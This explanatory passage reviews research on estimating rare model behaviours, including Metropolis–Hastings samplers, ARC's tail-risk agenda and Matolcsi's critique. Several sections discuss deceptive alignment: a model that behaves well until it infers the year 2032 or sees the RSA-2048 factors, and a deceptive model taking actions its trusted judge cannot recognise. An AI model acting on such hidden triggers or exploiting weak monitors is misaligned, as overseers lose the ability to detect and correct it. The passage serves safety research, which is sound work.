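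In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to whole completions. They gave TinyStories-8M, a small model for writing children's stories, the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros and studied the next 100 tokens. Among other things, they asked how often the model writes something very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. As in MHIS, they multiplied the original distribution by an exponential function of a score, but they used readability instead of the target logit. Each step requires no gradients and uses the model to regenerate everything after a random point in the current completion. Because the model generates the new text, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance ratio, which then depends only on the change in the readability score.

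Dorman and colleagues also have a better way to estimate normalising constants. They ran walks at ten strengths of bias in each direction, rather than relying on a single altered distribution as MHIS does, and added 200,000 ordinary completions. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so they can solve for all the constants together and link the most extreme samples back to the original distribution.

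The walks generated about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as in the 4.2 million completions that Dorman and colleagues sampled directly for comparison. The walks reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. Unlike Wu and Hilton, Dorman and colleagues had no reference values for these rare completions. Doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by nearly their full size, and they conclude only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Some strongly biased walks got stuck in repetitive text, where almost any rewrite would lower the score. The approach also needs a score that changes gradually, so for a yes-or-no property such as "unsafe", one would have to find a related quantity that does, such as a count of suspicious words.

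Two other methods also estimate h(x) for a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample responses from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then reweight them. They match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Direct sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one such output in 500 tries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and use the model's internal activations to identify partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They copy these, drop some of the others and adjust the weights to compensate. If the activations are a poor guide, the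 estimate is noisier but still unbiased, even in a finite sample.

RARETRAP, a method from September 2026, returns to random inputs but evaluates whole responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a random prompt leads to a response that has at least 20,000 tokens, or to one that repeats itself almost entirely. To generate a prompt, they draw 200 random numbers, convert them into 40 points in a small language model's token embedding space, and take the token nearest to each point. The model under test can be different from this small model, and they need only its responses.

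Eshra and colleagues search in levels, starting with 1,000 random prompts. They keep the 10% with the longest responses, then use Metropolis–Hastings steps to generate 900 more prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest one kept. They repeat this until at least 10% of the responses reach the target length. For Qwen3-14B, with prompts based on its own token representations, the first cutoff was 440 tokens and the second was 645. After that, 33% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.0033, using 2,800 responses in total.

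Models can be compared using prompts based on a single small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten open-weight models, and was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The open-weight models always output the most likely next token, so only the prompts were random. The two commercial models ran with their default settings, so their outputs were random as well.

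These figures depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For one Nemotron model, the estimate was 0.545 with prompts from the model's own token representations and 0.0093 with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as comparisons under a controlled distribution, not as failure rates in real use. In the four cases they checked against direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, and their smallest estimate, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, is 23 times the highest probability in Wu and Hilton's test.

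## What the estimates can and cannot do about worst-case behaviour

Suppose a model does something unacceptable on one input in 100 million. A developer who tests it on a million inputs has a 99% chance of missing the failure. If users then send the model ten billion inputs, it will fail about 100 times. Many faults would be tolerable at that rate, but ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concerns behaviour that must never occur, such as an AI engineering assistant suggesting an action that creates a doomsday device.

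A failure can also become more common after testing. Users may search for inputs that make the model misbehave, sometimes with more resources than the developer's testers had. Hilton gives this kind of shift in inputs as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, because an event with P = 10⁻⁹ on the test inputs may be frequent on later ones.

### A model that waits for 2032

The most worrying shift is one that the model detects and uses as its cue to misbehave. In deceptive alignment, a model with harmful aims behaves well while it believes that it may be in training. Hilton imagines a model that works out the current year from every input and behaves normally until it concludes that 2032 has arrived. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice details that don't fit, such as an unlikely president.

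Hilton proposes randomising the details that nobody can predict. Most of the resulting articles would still look fake, but a few might convince the model by luck. If three details each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of looking right, one article in a billion would convince it. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss that article, but a method accurate at probabilities of 10⁻⁹ would reveal the problem. The testers would only need to define a distribution wide enough to include some convincing articles, instead of writing one themselves.

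ARC suggests using testers' procedure for finding bad inputs as the distribution p. One can then estimate how likely the procedure is to produce a bad input, even if it never has. Another option is to add noise to the training inputs. With maximum noise, the inputs become uniformly random text. This distribution is certain to include any trigger of the right length, but most of the triggers in it would be unlike the inputs the model will receive in use.

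A rough estimate can be enough to expose a deceptive model. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident. A deceptive model that mistook one test in a trillion for real deployment would therefore take such actions much more often than a benign one.

### Measuring a risk or training it away

A developer could cite an estimated risk as evidence that a model is safe. This requires p to match the inputs the model will receive in deployment, and nobody can specify that distribution. MHIS reweights its samples to estimate the probability under p, so it can't correct for a p that is wrong.

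David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, illustrates the difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation* (2025). Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2 × 10⁻⁴)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

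The other use of the estimate is in training. One process looks for distributions on which the estimate is high, and another adjusts the model to lower it. Here p doesn't need to match real use, as long as it gives the triggers enough probability for the method to detect them. Matolcsi considers this use promising, even with much simpler tools than the ones ARC hopes to build.

With MHIS, training the estimate down amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them differently. A count of hits doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters, so suppose that the model samples its output and gives t with probability h(x). The gradient of P = Σ p(x)h(x) with respect to the parameters is

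∇P = Σ p(x) · ∇h(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x) · ∇ln h(x).

The factor h(x) removes nearly all the inputs on which the model is very unlikely to output t, leaving an average over the triggering inputs that the walk has found. Each training step makes t less likely on those inputs. The weights p(x)/q(x) have to stay fixed during the step because, in MHIS, they shrink as the target logit rises, so differentiating through them would push the target logit up on the inputs that trigger t.

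Hilton stresses that an estimate also needs the bad inputs to be representative, whereas adversarial training does not. If the walk finds only one of two equally likely families of triggering inputs, training on that family could reduce the estimate to zero while half the original risk remained. Choosing the model with the lowest estimate from many candidates would similarly favour models whose triggers the walk cannot find. Matolcsi worries more generally that training against an estimate of a low probability may lower the estimate without lowering the risk, unless the estimate is very reliable.

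### Triggers that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center uses the hash function SHA-256 to show that a search for triggering inputs can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256 turns an input into a string of 256 bits. Computing the string is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given string.

Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the rare output is one particular string. Changing a single token scrambles the whole hash, so no input is recognisably closer to a solution than any other. A random walk therefore does no better than guessing, which would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Yet if we treat the 256 bits as fair coin flips, we can easily calculate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

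The same problem can arise at the probabilities that Wu and Hilton tested. If a model misbehaved whenever the hash of its input began with 30 zero bits, P would be 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. An MHIS run of 98,304 steps would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a triggering input, so the estimate would nearly always be zero.

The coin-flip calculation is a reasoned guess, which can be sensible without being exactly right. ARC gives the example of a function that is equally likely to return 0 on all N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them. If it's too hard to find out which, 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate of the fraction of inputs on which it returns 1, although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. The coin-flip calculation also requires knowing that the model is computing a hash, which means examining how the model works.

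Hilton hopes a method that analyses the model's internals could handle the 2032 case in a similar way. It might identify three neurons that each detect one detail of an article, and show that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. It could then estimate the probability of that combination without an article that produces it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a numerical example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes roughly three million samples in total, whereas observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸.

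Training a model to lower an estimate of this kind could remove behaviour even if adversarial training would never find an input that triggers it. Latent adversarial training also does not need a triggering input. It searches for changes to the model's internal activations that cause a bad output, and trains the model to avoid that output despite the changes.

### What the experiments left out

Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler than the 2032 scenario. They drew every input token independently, and a newspaper article generated that way would be gibberish. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a separate generative model's output as the input distribution instead. Each MHIS step would then take more computation, because changing one token would alter the generative model's probabilities for all later tokens.

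The rare event was also a single output token, which a developer could block with a filter. The behaviour that worries ARC involves long responses or actions in the outside world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. When an audience member raised this after his talk, Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to cover many steps of generation, possibly including programs that the model runs, and said that this sounded "scarily ambitious". The samplers for whole responses meet part of this requirement, but they too rely on finding examples of the rare response.

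The estimates also require a definition of the bad event that a computer can check. For "the model writes buggy code", the Alignment Research Center proposes giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs and checking whether the answer ends in "YES". For catastrophes, its proposed judge is a weaker model that developers trust. The judge could have more time than the stronger model, question that model about its proposal, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

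ARC acknowledges that such a judge can miss harmful actions and flag harmless ones. If the judge has no chance of recognising some harmful action, a stronger, deceptive model that knows this can take that action and still have an estimated risk of zero. If the judge sometimes flags harmless actions, it may do so for a benign model more often than it catches a deceptive model's harmful ones, and the estimate can't distinguish the two models. ARC has not prioritised this problem because it considers estimation more likely to be the obstacle.

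### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

ARC concludes from cases like SHA-256 that low-probability estimation will ultimately need methods that analyse a model's internals. Matolcsi objects that the 2024 experiments were a negative result for this programme, since QLD, the method based on ARC's ideas, did worse than importance sampling. Hilton accepts that importance sampling did better and bases the case for analysing internals on theory. QLD scored better than MHIS in a later test by Parulekar and Liu, which weakens the objection somewhat. But QLD uses only the model's final activations, so its score is weak evidence for methods that would analyse the whole network.

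Matolcsi also doubts that such methods could ever answer the questions that matter. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave the factors of RSA-2048 as an example of a trigger that testers could not include in any distribution. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a challenge. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the correct factors, which it could check with one multiplication. Somebody will eventually have enough computing power to find them, and the model would then misbehave. A test distribution that guessed primes of about the right length would include a correct factor with a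 probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimate of such a small risk would be useless for training, because the signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

Hilton's talk gives a partial answer, that one may be able to define a distribution without being able to sample from it. His example is the set of inputs whose hashes begin with many zeros, and "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" would be another. A method based on reasoning about the model might be able to use such a description, but MHIS could not, because its walks start from inputs drawn from p. The testers would still have to think of RSA-2048 to write the description.

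ARC admits that its proposals for building test distributions would miss some deceptive models. It hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that any information the model has about a future opportunity also enters the estimate. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and says he still can't explain what it means to know as much as the model here. He argues that if it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own trigger, the task is no easier than getting the model to reveal any other belief it hides, which is the problem ARC started with.

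ARC's position on unknown input distributions has developed since then. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, proposes learning about the inputs from data while still analysing the model's internals, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers but nothing has shaped the world's inputs to do so. This would help with common correlations, but less with Matolcsi's three rare properties, because two examples of each are too few to show how often all three coincide. According to the same post, ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

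### Matching sampling

ARC now organises its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures, roughly, that every type of network has an estimator, and that every setting of the network's parameters has a short explanation of their structure. Given the explanation and enough time to run the network N times, the estimator would predict the network's average output with a squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The error is averaged over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because for a single question the explanation could just contain the answer.

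The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it may not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones without a reason based on the network's structure. This rule is meant to guard against models that behave well only when someone is checking.

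Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough for rare outputs. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of P², which is smaller than sampling's P(1 − P)/N whenever P is below about 1/N. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure it could exploit.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far. It studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method takes the mean and covariance of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. It also tracks higher-order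 cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and so measure how far the activations depart from one.

The rare event was a unit in the last hidden layer receiving a value above 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the method used about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. At probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its typical error was under 30% of the true value, whereas sampling with the same budget would typically be off by ten times the true value. The method outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probability was close to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

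These results hold only for certain networks. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) measures computation by counting arithmetic operations rather than running time. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the code is not optimised for speed.

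The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. According to ARC, training can make specific high-order relationships between units important, and the method would have to track the right ones. The three neurons in Hilton's 2032 example would form one such relationship. A layer of 256 units contains about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four, so checking every group soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator as advice.

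In November 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights was trained. As of late September 2026, ARC had announced no results for fully trained networks on its blog. A public contest that ARC runs with AIcrowd also uses random networks, and its organisers describe the trained case as "remarkably hard". In the June 2026 post, ARC's researcher says that the team does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

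Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
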